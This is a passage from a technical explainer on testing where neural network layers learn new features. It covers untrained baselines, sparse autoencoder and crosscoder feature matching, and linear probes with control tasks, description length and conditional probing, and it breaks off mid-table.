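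One then records the activations of every layer in the trained network and in the same network with its initial weights, and calculates the score for both. In the XOR example, a suitable score is the squared distance between points with the same label divided by the squared distance between neighbours. Suppose that after training, the first layer has one group of neurons per input and the second layer codes only the label. Suppose also that both layers are very wide and that the untrained baseline has ReLU units with random weights.

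| Network | Input | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 2 | 1.47 | 1.35 |
| Trained weights | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Random layers also lower the ratio, so a fall from one layer to the next isn't enough to show that training formed new relations between features. The first trained layer lowers the ratio to 1, compared with 1.47 for the same layer before training. The second trained layer lowers it from 1 to 0, but the untrained network is a poor comparison because its second layer receives different activations from the trained one.

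A better control feeds the trained first layer's activations through the second layer's initial weights. These activations are all at right angles to each other, and a wide random layer keeps the distances between them equal, so the ratio stays at 1. The whole fall from 1 to 0 therefore comes from the learned changes in the second layer's weights. In a residual network, one can apply the same control to a block, adding the block's input back to its output with both the initial and the trained weights.

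Several results would count against a new relation in a layer:

- The preceding layer already has the relation to the same degree.
- The layer's initial weights produce it from the same input.
- The label is separable, but a readout trained on some conditions does no better on the others than it does with the layer's initial weights.
- The score is no higher than when one randomly reassigns the conditions to the two groups.
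- The result disappears when one leaves out a single condition or a few unusual inputs.

The baseline for generalization should be measured rather than assumed to be 50%. In the XOR example, the random layer scored 0% because the geometry of the inputs led the readout to predict the wrong label every time. A trained layer that scored 50% would have changed the relation substantially, even though its readout would be no better than guessing.

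A negative result also applies only to the relation tested. Saxe and colleagues trained a network to map the same four items from seven separate sets of inputs to some of seven sets of outputs. The inputs had no similarity across sets, but the first hidden layer learned to represent each item similarly regardless of which input set it came from, even for sets that never shared an output during training. A test of whether the layer had grouped different items together would have missed this, because the learned relation was between versions of the same item.

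## Matching individual features between layers and checkpoints

Researchers must choose a relation before they can test for it, so the test can't reveal a feature that nobody thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders instead list a layer's features without using labels. Researchers can then search for each feature in the preceding layer, or in an earlier checkpoint (a copy of the network saved during training). A feature without a match may be new, but the match can also be missing for other reasons.

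### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a layer's activation vector h as a sum of a few learned directions:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Here z lists how active each feature is, σ sets most of z's entries to zero, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. The columns form a dictionary, which usually has many more features than the layer has neurons. Training reduces the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖² and keeps z sparse, either by penalizing its entries or by keeping only the k largest.

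For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation vector (3, 4) equals 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, but it also equals 5 times the third. Sparsity favours the latter description because it uses only one active feature.

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for several layers or checkpoints. For checkpoints, it computes

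f(x) = σ(Σ_θ W_enc^θ a^θ(x) + b_enc) and â^θ(x) = W_dec^θ f(x) + b_dec^θ,

where a^θ(x) is the activation vector at checkpoint θ. All checkpoints share the feature activities f(x), but each has its own direction for every feature, so no separate matching step is necessary. If a feature's direction vector has almost zero length at some checkpoint, the feature contributes almost nothing there.

### Tracing features to the preceding layer

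In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) looked for the origin of each feature in Gemma 2 2B, a language model with 26 layers. They used published SAEs with about 16,000 features per layer. For each feature in the running total after a layer, they found the most similar direction in each of three other dictionaries, which described the running total before the layer, the output of its attention part and the output of its feedforward part. They measured similarity as the cosine of the angle between two directions.

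| Similarity to the running total before the layer | Similarity to the attention or feedforward output | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Carried over |
| High | High | Altered by this layer |
| Low | High | New in this layer |
| Low | Low | Unexplained |

The cut-off between high and low cosine similarity varies by layer. For comparison, a random direction's best match among 16,000 other random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would have a cosine similarity of about 0.08.

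To check the scores, Laptev and colleagues took 250 texts from each of four datasets and picked five tokens per text. For every active feature, they recorded which of its three best matches were also active. Features with similar directions tended to be active together. After layer 18, fewer features had an active match only in the feedforward output, and more had one only in the preceding running total. They conclude that later layers form fewer new features.

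However, the largest group had no active match, which Laptev and colleagues say may be just a matching error. The same feature could also fall into different groups at different tokens. One layer 7 feature had a cosine similarity of 0.82 with a feedforward feature and 0.30 with a feature from the preceding layer. They classified it as altered, but it would have counted as new under the 0.5 cut-off from another of their experiments. The quality of the dictionaries also matters. Attention matches were rare in Gemma but common in a Llama model, and Laptev and colleagues suspect they did not train their own attention SAEs for Gemma well enough.

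Match rates can also be far lower. In SAEs for models of gene activity in single cells, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) found that only 2–3% of a layer's features matched one in the adjacent layer. This could mean each layer rebuilds its features, but that interpretation depends on how often features would match between two SAEs trained on the same layer.

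All of these comparisons are within a trained network, so a feature that is new at a given depth was not necessarily learned during training.

### Following features through training

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 of the 154 public checkpoints of two Pythia language models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They mainly studied one middle layer of each. Most features followed one of two patterns. Some existed in the untrained network, weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered and then slowly faded. Others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000, and most of these lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints.

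Features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which detect that a sequence is repeating, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Before step 1,000, the loss fell mainly because the model learned how often words and pairs of words occur. A model can therefore improve a lot before a crosscoder detects many new features.

Ge and colleagues also trained smaller crosscoders on each of the 12 layers of the 160-million-parameter model. In layers 0 and 1, most features had existed since initialization, while most middle layers resembled the one they had studied in detail. The result for layers 0 and 1 is plausible because early layers have many features for single tokens, and random weights already give each token its own vector. But the evidence for each layer is only a plot of 50 randomly chosen features.

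The length of a direction vector indirectly measures whether a feature is present. Ge and colleagues checked this measure by training probes at each checkpoint to predict when a feature was active. Probe error and vector length had an average correlation of −0.867, so length is a good indicator. It can still miss weak features, because the crosscoder's training loss includes a penalty for each contribution. If the penalty is 0.3 times the size of a contribution, the loss is lowest when the crosscoder leaves out any contribution smaller than 0.15.

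Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, instead trained a separate SAE for each of seven checkpoints and four layers in two Pythia models. They matched features between consecutive checkpoints if their activations on 20,000 tokens had a correlation of at least 0.5, and counted a feature with no match in the earlier checkpoint as a birth. Matching by activity has an advantage over matching by direction because the features that lasted longest already responded to much the same tokens at step 1,000 as at the end of training, but their directions were still nearly unrelated to the final ones.

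The table shows the number of active features in the 160-million-parameter model.

| Layer | Untrained | Step 1,000 | Step 10,000 | Step 80,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,074 | 821 | 851 | 820 | 908 |
| 5 | 858 | 789 | 963 | 952 | 790 |
| 8 | 725 | 830 | 954 | 731 | 673 |
| 11 | 670 | 758 | 838 | 612 | 37 |
| Total | 3,327 | 3,198 | 3,606 | 3,115 | 2,408 |

The untrained network had more active features than the trained one, so a large number of features is not evidence of learning. The collapse in layer 11 isn't evidence of forgetting either, since the model's loss kept falling. The layer's activations had become concentrated in about 13 directions, and this kind of SAE describes such concentrated activations badly. Training the SAE on ten times as much data barely changed the count, from 37 features to 38.

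Stecher and colleagues report that the number of births per training step fell about 40-fold in the first 1% of training. Uneven spacing between checkpoints could exaggerate such a fall. If matching errors produced 500 false births in every comparison, the rate would fall 40-fold, from 0.5 per step over the first 1,000 steps to 0.0125 per step over a later gap of 40,000. But the total that Stecher and colleagues report also fell, from 1.288 million births in the first 1,000 steps to 154,000 in the next 9,000, counting each birth once for every token that activated the new feature.

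Their counts also leave out rare features, because a feature had to be active on at least 0.5% of tokens.

Comparing only neighbouring checkpoints or layers can make a returning feature look new. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) trained crosscoders on sets of two or three checkpoints and estimated how much each feature affected the output at each checkpoint. A feature for the letters "man" had 52% of its total effect after 1 billion tokens of training, 1% after 4 billion and 46% after 286 billion. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) reports that some semantic features also reactivate across layers.

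### Why a missing match need not mean a new feature

Two SAEs trained on the same layer can learn different dictionaries. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the random initial weights. They counted two features as a match if the cosine similarity between their directions was at least 0.7. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, so comparing two SAEs trained on the same layer would leave about a quarter of the features without a match.

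This error rate varies with depth, which can distort comparisons between layers. In GPT-2 and Gemma 2, dictionaries for later layers were generally more reproducible, so later layers would seem to carry over more features even if every layer formed equally many new ones. This could explain part of the pattern that Laptev and colleagues found in Gemma 2. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested additional layers in several models and also found large differences, with between 6% and 71% of features shared across seeds.

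Feature stability also depends on the SAE's settings. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable with 64 active at a time, 56% with 128 and almost none with 256. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81% of features were stable when they used a penalty instead of a fixed number of active features, but the SAE then explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%.

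Two SAEs can also describe the same part of activation space with different features. Suppose one describes a four-dimensional subspace with its four axes, and another uses (1, 1, 1, 1)/2, (1, 1, −1, −1)/2, (1, −1, 1, −1)/2 and (1, −1, −1, 1)/2. Both sets span the same space, but no cosine between them exceeds 0.5, so no features match. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features were concentrated in subspaces that recurred across runs. They reproduced the effect in artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Those 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time, while the other 80 almost always reappeared.

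An SAE can reconstruct its data accurately and still miss most of the true features. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) trained SAEs on data built from 256 known features. Reconstruction was almost perfect, but under every setting the SAEs recovered fewer than 4% of the true features on average. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with a learned feature was at least 0.95. The SAEs also used about ten times too many features at once, so the result may not hold for sparser dictionaries.

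Dictionaries of different sizes divide features differently. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains, a small SAE may have one feature for "bank", while a larger one has separate features for investment banks and river banks. Let b be the direction for "bank" and c a direction at right angles to it that distinguishes the two meanings. If the larger SAE represents the two meanings as b + 1.2c and b − 1.2c, both have a cosine of 0.64 with b, so neither matches "bank" at a cut-off of 0.7. Even with a lower cut-off, one-to-one matching would leave one of them unmatched and count it as new.

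A feature can also absorb part of another. For example, a feature for words starting with S may stop responding to "short" once the dictionary has a feature for that word. The first feature's activity then changes even if the layer's representation doesn't.

A plausible explanation of a feature is weak evidence that training produced it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted SAEs to Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, the automatic interpretability scores were similar to those for trained models. Reproducibility does distinguish trained models from random ones, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of stable features was much lower in a randomly initialized GPT-2.

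New features are especially hard to count early in training. If features of the untrained network rarely match even a second dictionary for the same network, few will match the next checkpoint. Stecher and colleagues matched features by activity rather than direction, so the size of the problem in their data is unclear. When they repeated the work with other random initializations, the number of long-lasting features varied by at most 12%, but matching errors are least likely to affect those features.

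### Controls and how well they work

The most direct control is to measure how often features match between two dictionaries trained on the same layer with different seeds. Suppose 60% of a layer's features match one in the preceding layer, and 75% match across seeds. If carried-over features also match 75% of the time, then 0.60/0.75 = 80% of the layer's features were carried over. The other 20% would be new, even though 40% had no match in the preceding layer.

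Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute, so *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* predicts a feature's stability from six statistics of a single run. Given one stable and one unstable feature, this method ranks them correctly 86.9% of the time, compared with 61.0% using only how often each feature is active. Restricting a comparison to stable features removes many features that wrongly appear new, but it could also remove real new features that the SAE represents inconsistently.

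Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on up to 10 billion tokens and found that longer training reduced the share of unstable features until it levelled off at about 8%. Pooling features from several runs worked better. They removed near-duplicates from the pool and built a new SAE from the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, this SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one and had fewer unstable features, although some features became less reproducible again during that training.

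Researchers can match features by their decoder directions or by the encoder weights that detect them, but agreement between the two methods is a weaker check. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that the methods can agree on most pairs even when far fewer are closely aligned. A one-to-one assignment gives every feature a partner, even if the match is poor. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) proposes also reporting how many matched pairs have similar effects on the output.

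Training dictionaries to correspond with one another raises match rates but makes those rates harder to interpret. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, trained each layer's features to predict those of the next layer. Across eight language models, the features of neighbouring layers corresponded more closely than with comparable SAEs. The language models were the same in both cases, so the number of matches depends partly on how the dictionaries are trained.

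The probes that Ge and colleagues used can check a missing match without a second dictionary. Researchers can train a probe on the preceding layer to predict when the unmatched feature is active. If the probe succeeds, the preceding layer already contained the information, so the missing match is not evidence that the later layer created it. Running the same test on the untrained network shows whether the feature was decodable before training.

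## Training readouts on each layer

Probes can test any label a researcher chooses, not just the activity of an unmatched feature. A probe study has four steps:

1. Freeze the trained network.
2. Run labelled inputs through it and record each layer's activations.
3. Train a separate classifier on each layer to predict the label.
4. Measure each classifier's accuracy on held-out inputs and plot it against depth.

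The most common probe is linear. It computes softmax(Wh_ℓ + b), where softmax turns the scores for the possible labels into probabilities.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained linear probes on the layers of several image networks. The table shows how often probes placed after different blocks of a trained ResNet-50 misclassified ImageNet photographs.

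| Block | 1 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 13 | 14 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe error | 94% | 87% | 76% | 77% | 67% | 51% | 41% | 31% |

The probes' error fell at nearly every block, even though the training loss directly rewards linear separability only at the last layer. But Alain and Bengio pooled each filter's output over the whole image, which left 256 numbers per image after the first block and 2,048 after the last. Later probes may have done better partly because they had more inputs.

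Probes can also expose layers that training left unused. Alain and Bengio built a 128-layer network for MNIST with a connection that bypassed the first half. The network trained successfully, but the probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the first half.

### What a rising curve means

A layer with fixed weights computes its output from its input alone, so it cannot add information about the label. In symbols,

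I(y; h_ℓ) ≤ I(y; h_{ℓ−1}),

where y is the label and I is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. If accuracy rises from one layer to the next, the later layer has made the label easier to predict, but the information was already there.

In a language model, this limit applies to all the token representations in a layer taken together. A single word's representation can still gain information from other words through attention. For example, the initial vector for "love" doesn't show whether the word is a noun or a verb, but in "love is blind" a later layer's vector for the word can show that it is a noun.

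*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) proposes a measure that can rise with depth. It counts only the information that a chosen family of probes, V, can extract:

I_V(h → y) = H_V(y) − H_V(y | h).

Here H_V(y | h) is the lowest average loss, in bits, that any probe in the family can reach with h as input, and H_V(y) is the lowest that any can reach without it. For linear probes on XOR, usable information is 0 bits at the input and 1 bit after a wide random layer, while the mutual information is 1 bit at both.

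### Untrained baselines

A label can become easier to read without any training, as XOR shows. In an untrained network for MNIST, Alain and Bengio's probes had an error of about 8% on the pixels and 2% after the random layers, with the largest improvement at the first ReLU. A trained network's probe curve therefore needs to be compared with an untrained network's.

To isolate each layer's own contribution, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, give its trained and random weights the same inputs, as in the layer-by-layer test on XOR. They don't use labels. For each convolutional layer, they take the small patches of input that its filters process and fit a linear decoder to reconstruct those patches from the layer's output. The score is

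R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the patches),

so 1 means perfect reconstruction and 0 means no better than predicting the average patch.

In seven of nine ImageNet networks, R² fell from about 1 in the first layer with filters larger than one pixel to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last such layer. Much of this loss depends on how many directions the input varies along compared with the number of output channels. Spiridonov and colleagues estimated the effect of training by subtracting the R² for random weights from the R² for trained weights. The average difference was negative in 10 of 13 trained networks, so training usually made layers preserve slightly less of their input. In three of those ten, the difference was less than 0.01 in magnitude, which they consider too small to distinguish from the effect of the choice of decoder.

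Layers can learn something even when the difference is near zero, because the effects of training can largely cancel. In ResNet-50, the average difference was −0.003. Giving random weights the trained layers' singular vectors (the directions that a weight matrix stretches) raised R² by 0.035, but giving them the trained singular values lowered it by 0.021, and matching how often the trained neurons were active lowered it by 0.022.

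Using the same inputs also helps locate the cause of a difference. In VGG-16, the last layer's R² was 0.98 after training on CIFAR-10 but only 0.75 after training on CIFAR-100. Averaged over all layers, the two networks' R² differed by 0.124 with trained weights and 0.123 with random ones. The difference therefore came from the inputs reaching the layers rather than from what each layer did to them. However, R² does not distinguish a layer that removes irrelevant detail from one that loses useful detail.

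### Control tasks and selectivity

Even held-out accuracy can reflect memorization by the probe. When researchers test whether a layer encodes parts of speech, most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences, so a probe that can identify each word can memorize its usual tag.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this with a second task that has no linguistic content. They give every distinct word a random tag, drawn with the frequencies of the real tags, and use it wherever the word occurs. They then train the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict these random tags. The probe's selectivity is

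selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

They applied this to ELMo, an early language model with two context-sensitive layers on top of a layer of fixed word vectors. For the untrained baseline, they kept the trained word vectors but gave the layer above them random weights. The table shows their results with linear probes for parts of speech.

| Layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
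|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The probe on layer 1 is the most accurate, and the probe on layer 2 is barely more accurate than one on random weights. But layer 2 beats layer 1 by 5.4 points on selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe on layer 1 relies more on recognizing individual words, which are easier to identify closer to the input.

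From layer 1 to layer 2, accuracy fell by 0.6 points on the real tags and by 6.0 on the random ones. A layer can therefore become more selective just by losing information about which word it is processing, so the reversal doesn't prove that layer 2 represents parts of speech better.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a related problem. Its probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By this measure, it was the least selective probe in the study, although the other tests suggested the opposite. Accuracy on random tags depends on what the representation contains as well as on how much the probe can memorize.

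### Description length

Another approach is to measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures this effort as the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who has only the representations. Labels that are easier to predict from the representations take fewer bits.

In the "online" version, the sender transmits the first block of labels without a probe. Both people then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, use it to compress the next block, and repeat. With K possible labels and blocks ending at t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the total length is

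L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_i(labels t_i + 1 to t_{i+1}),

where p_i is the probability given by the probe trained on the first t_i labels.

Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels, and each takes 1 bit while a probe is guessing and 0.1 bits once it has learned the pattern. If a probe learns the pattern from 100 examples, the message takes 100 + 900 × 0.1 = 190 bits. If another probe needs 500 examples, the message takes 500 + 500 × 0.1 = 550 bits. The two probes could have the same final accuracy.

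In ELMo's word vectors, a large probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), because each word keeps the same random tag in every context. The description length was shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits against 302. Across ten probe designs, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Changing the random seed could change whether layer 1 or layer 2 of ELMo had the higher accuracy, but description length was consistently shorter for layer 1 (96 kilobits, against 115 for layer 2). This counts against the reversed ranking that selectivity gives.

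The measure also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly. On another set of part-of-speech data, layer 1 had an accuracy of 97.8% in the trained network and 95.7% in one with random weights, but the description lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits. Voita and Titov also tested a "variational" code, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights as well as the labels. They report that the two codes agree, but the codes ordered the trained and random versions of ELMo's second layer differently when the task was to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing. The variational code gave 56.8 kilobits for the trained version and 54.3 for the random one, while the online code gave 55 and 65.

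### What a layer adds beyond an earlier one

Subtracting an earlier layer's probe accuracy from a later one's can hide what the later layer contributes. Suppose the word alone determines the tag for 80% of tokens, and the other 20% have two equally likely tags. A probe on the word vectors gets all of the first group and half of the second right, for 90% accuracy. Suppose also that a later layer encodes only the correct tags of the ambiguous tokens. A probe on that layer gets those 20% right and, if it guesses a quarter of the rest correctly, has 40% accuracy. The later layer therefore scores 50 points lower, even though it resolves every ambiguity.

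Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, instead give the probe both representations and measure the improvement over the earlier one alone:

gain = Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0]).

Here B is the earlier representation, h is the later one, and Perf is the probe's performance. The zeros in the second term keep the probe's input the same size. In the example, the probe scores 100% with both representations together, so the gain is 10 points.

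This method can test whether word identity explains layer 1's higher accuracy in ELMo. With a coarse set of 17 tags, subtracting the score for word vectors gave 0.20 bits for layer 1 and 0.16 for layer 2, while the conditional gains were 0.22 and 0.20. Conditioning on the word vectors therefore halved layer 1's lead but didn't reverse it. Word identity distorts the comparison, as Hewitt and Liang suspected, but their selectivity scores overcorrected for it.

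In RoBERTa, a 12-layer transformer, ordinary probing suggested that information about parts of speech decays in later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already in the word vectors decays, while the information that depends on context lasts into much deeper layers. For names and sentiment, the two methods gave the same curves across layers.

One can look for the layer that learned something by using the preceding layer as B. A positive gain means the later layer made part of the label easier for this kind of probe to extract. If it learned to do this in training, its initial weights should produce a smaller gain on the same input.

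### How powerful a probe should be

Researchers disagree about whether probes should be simple. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the best-performing probe available, however complex it is. If the goal is to estimate mutual information, every probe gives a lower bound:

I(y; h) ≥ H(y) − (the probe's average loss).

For English parts of speech, the tags have an entropy H(y) of 3.61 bits. Pimentel and colleagues' best probe on the language model BERT had a loss of 0.23 bits, so BERT's representations contain at least 3.38 bits of information about the tags. A weaker probe would give a looser bound. They also object to penalizing memorization, because knowing a language partly means remembering its words.

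Pimentel and colleagues' argument makes probes less useful for comparing layers. They prove that if BERT gives every sentence a different representation, its representations contain exactly as much information about the tags as the sentences do. If every layer gives each sentence a different representation, a perfect probe that reads the whole sentence's representation would score the same at every layer. Pimentel and colleagues accept that perfect probes would tell us about language rather than about the representation, and they call for a precise definition of how easy information is to extract.

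Even strong probes don't extract all the information in a representation. In one study, researchers trained 50 probes on BERT and 50 on simple word vectors for each of eleven languages, and kept the best of each. In six languages, the best BERT probe did slightly worse than the best word-vector probe. This would be impossible with perfect probes, because BERT's representations also identify the words.

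A linear probe is usually better than a nonlinear one for locating changes between layers. The next layer begins by multiplying its input by a matrix, so a linear probe tests whether one such multiplication could pick out the label. It is also less able to memorize labels. In Hewitt and Liang's tests on ELMo's first layer, a probe with 1,000 hidden neurons beat the linear one by 0.1 points on real tags and 21.6 on random ones. Reducing the larger probe to ten hidden neurons lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points on real tags and 12.2 on random ones.

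However, linear probes can miss real structure. On the task of finding the word that another word depends on grammatically, accuracy rose from 89.0% with the simplest probe to 92.3% with one hidden layer. The probe with the hidden layer scored 93.0% on the control task, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the representation. Reporting several probe sizes, each with its controls, is safer than relying on only the smallest or largest probe.

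### When the label coincides with something else

A probe can also succeed by detecting something that is only correlated with the label. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses probes on a 70-billion-parameter model's activations to predict whether the model will give a certain kind of divergent response. Balanced accuracy, which weights both classes equally, rose from 0.63 at layer 0 to a peak of 0.866. But a probe on a much smaller model that never gave such responses reached 0.72, because the prompts that made the larger model diverge were more ambiguous. Only the remaining 14 points or so could reflect something specific to the larger model.

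Such confounds can also distort the shape of a layer curve. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) trained probes to predict language learners' proficiency. Their average lead over a baseline fell from 0.141 on familiar collections of texts to 0.043 on new ones, where which model had the best probe varied irregularly from layer to layer. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), accuracy on one label varied so little with depth that layers within one standard deviation of the peak covered nearly the whole network, so the peak's position does not show where the label became readable.

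Control tasks can target a particular confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will recover the answer. States from earlier in the reasoning recover the answer more often, so a probe could score well by recognizing position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position, and all 50 probes scored higher than this control.

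The same problem affects attempts to find when a model has settled on an answer. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that probes could predict a reasoning model's final answer to easy questions long before its written reasoning revealed it. The paper takes this to mean that the model has already settled on its answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) points out that a model's activations must also carry information about the words it is about to write. If the model is about to name its final answer, a probe can't distinguish a decision from preparation for the next word.

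To separate the two, Han and colleagues chose moments when Qwen3.5-4B was about to mention a wrong candidate and had not yet named the right one. They trained one probe to predict the next candidate mentioned and a second probe of the same kind to predict the final answer. All the examples came from reasoning that reached the correct answer.

| Target | Chance | Layer 16 | Layer 20 | Layer 24 | Layer 28 |
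|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next candidate mentioned | 23.4% | 20.4% | 90.6% | 94.6% | 96.6% |
| Final answer | 18.6% | 17.3% | 21.2% | 19.6% | 20.4% |

The candidate was always wrong at these moments, even though the first row looks like a layer curve for a decision made between layers 16 and 20. The final answer became readable just before the model wrote it in its conclusion. The probe's accuracy rose from 18.2% sixteen tokens before that point to 85.7% one token before it.

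This doesn't account for every early answer. Han and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions, using a probe that could draw on all the reasoning so far. At layer 22, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 62.8 percentage points, while the probe for the next option mentioned beat its baseline by 23.0. The probe could read the final answer even before the model had mentioned any option. But the model, task, positions and type of probe had all changed, so the experiments can't show which change reversed the result.

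### Why a failed probe does not show absence

A probe may fail because a layer encodes the label in a form or place that the probe can't read. Boppana and colleagues found that linear probes on single tokens predicted the final answer with near-chance accuracy at every layer. But probes that combined many tokens, with learned weights for each, could predict it from the second half of DeepSeek-R1's layers and the last three quarters of GPT-OSS's.

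Training the probe can also fail. Han and colleagues tried the probe that draws on all the reasoning so far on Qwen3.5-4B, using the task from their first experiment. Only 2 of the 12 probes for the next candidate improved their training loss. The simpler probe had predicted the next candidate with over 90% accuracy in the same model and task, though at different positions and with the model's thinking mode switched off. Checking the training loss reveals such failures. A probe that can't fit even its training examples provides little evidence about the layer.

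Another check is to plant a signal and see whether the probe detects it. In their first experiment, Han and colleagues added the correct candidate's representation to the activations and retrained the final-answer probe. Its accuracy rose from 22.1% without the signal to 97.5% with the full signal, 31.7% with a tenth of it and 24.9% with a thirtieth. The probe could therefore have detected a fairly weak signal of this kind, but the model might encode its answer along a different direction or more weakly.

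## Why a layer can encode a label that the output does not use

Even when a probe succeeds, the network's output may not depend on the label. Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations a and b, and the rest of the network computes the output 3a + 0b. If b is 1 for indoor photographs and −1 for outdoor ones, a probe can predict the label from b with 100% accuracy. But changing b from 1 to −1 does not change the output, because b has a weight of zero.

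The probe and the network apply weights to the same activations, but the probe's weights are trained to predict the label and needn't resemble the network's. Here the probe's weights are 0 for a and 1 for b, while the network's are 3 for a and 0 for b.

### Discarded directions, correlated labels and redundant copies

A layer can encode an unused label in neurons that affect the output. If the two activations are a + b and a − b, and the output is 1.5 times their sum, the output is again 3a. Both neurons now affect the output, but their difference, 2b, which encodes the label, does not.

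A wide layer can have many directions that the output does not use. If the last hidden layer has 512 neurons and the network computes ten class scores from them, the scores depend on at most ten directions. Activations can vary along the other 502 without affecting any score. Earlier layers can also contain directions that a later layer discards. An unused label can easily persist through residual blocks because they pass on their input.

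A label can also be decodable because it correlates with a feature that the output does use. Suppose the layer has only one neuron, which detects sofas, and classifying photographs with sofas as indoors and all others as outdoors is correct 90% of the time. A probe for "indoors" then reaches 90% accuracy, but the output is the same for a sofa in a garden as for a sofa in a living room. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech.

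For the same reason, a label with higher probe accuracy isn't necessarily more important to the model. In *Beyond Decodability* (2026), probes on the speech model wav2vec2-base identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. These figures depend on how easy each label is to extract and on what it correlates with.

A layer may also contain several copies of a label. If two of its values, b and c, both equal the label and the output is 3b, a probe on c predicts the label perfectly even though changing c doesn't affect the output. If the output is instead the sign of b + c, the network uses both copies, but setting either one to zero doesn't change the output. The network may therefore use a label even if changing one copy has no effect. Similarly, a layer may have learned something even if resetting it alone doesn't hurt performance.

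A label can also be decodable at every layer but affect the output at only a few. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe distinguished two tasks perfectly at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model for text and images, because the tasks used different words. But interventions affected the output only in a limited range of layers, centred on layer 5.

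A probe's weights are a poor guide to what the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) removed sparse autoencoder features from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed up to 27% of outputs. Removing the same number of features changed 6% of outputs when the features mattered only to the probe, and 1% when they were random.

### Making a property useless for the task

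In most real tasks, nobody knows which properties a network needs, so some researchers have designed training tasks for which this is known. An early example, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020), used MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The network has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

For one version of the task, they trained a network only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help predict the answer. They trained a second network on the same number of pairs from the full collection. Then they probed both networks for tense, using sentences in both tenses. They repeated the experiment for whether the subject was singular and for whether the object was singular. To keep the probes from memorizing the label of each word, they used different words in the training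 and test sentences at the position that determined the label.

The table shows probe accuracy for a recurrent network that averages its activations over the sentence. Chance is 50%.

| Word vectors at the start | Property in the training data | Tense | Subject | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
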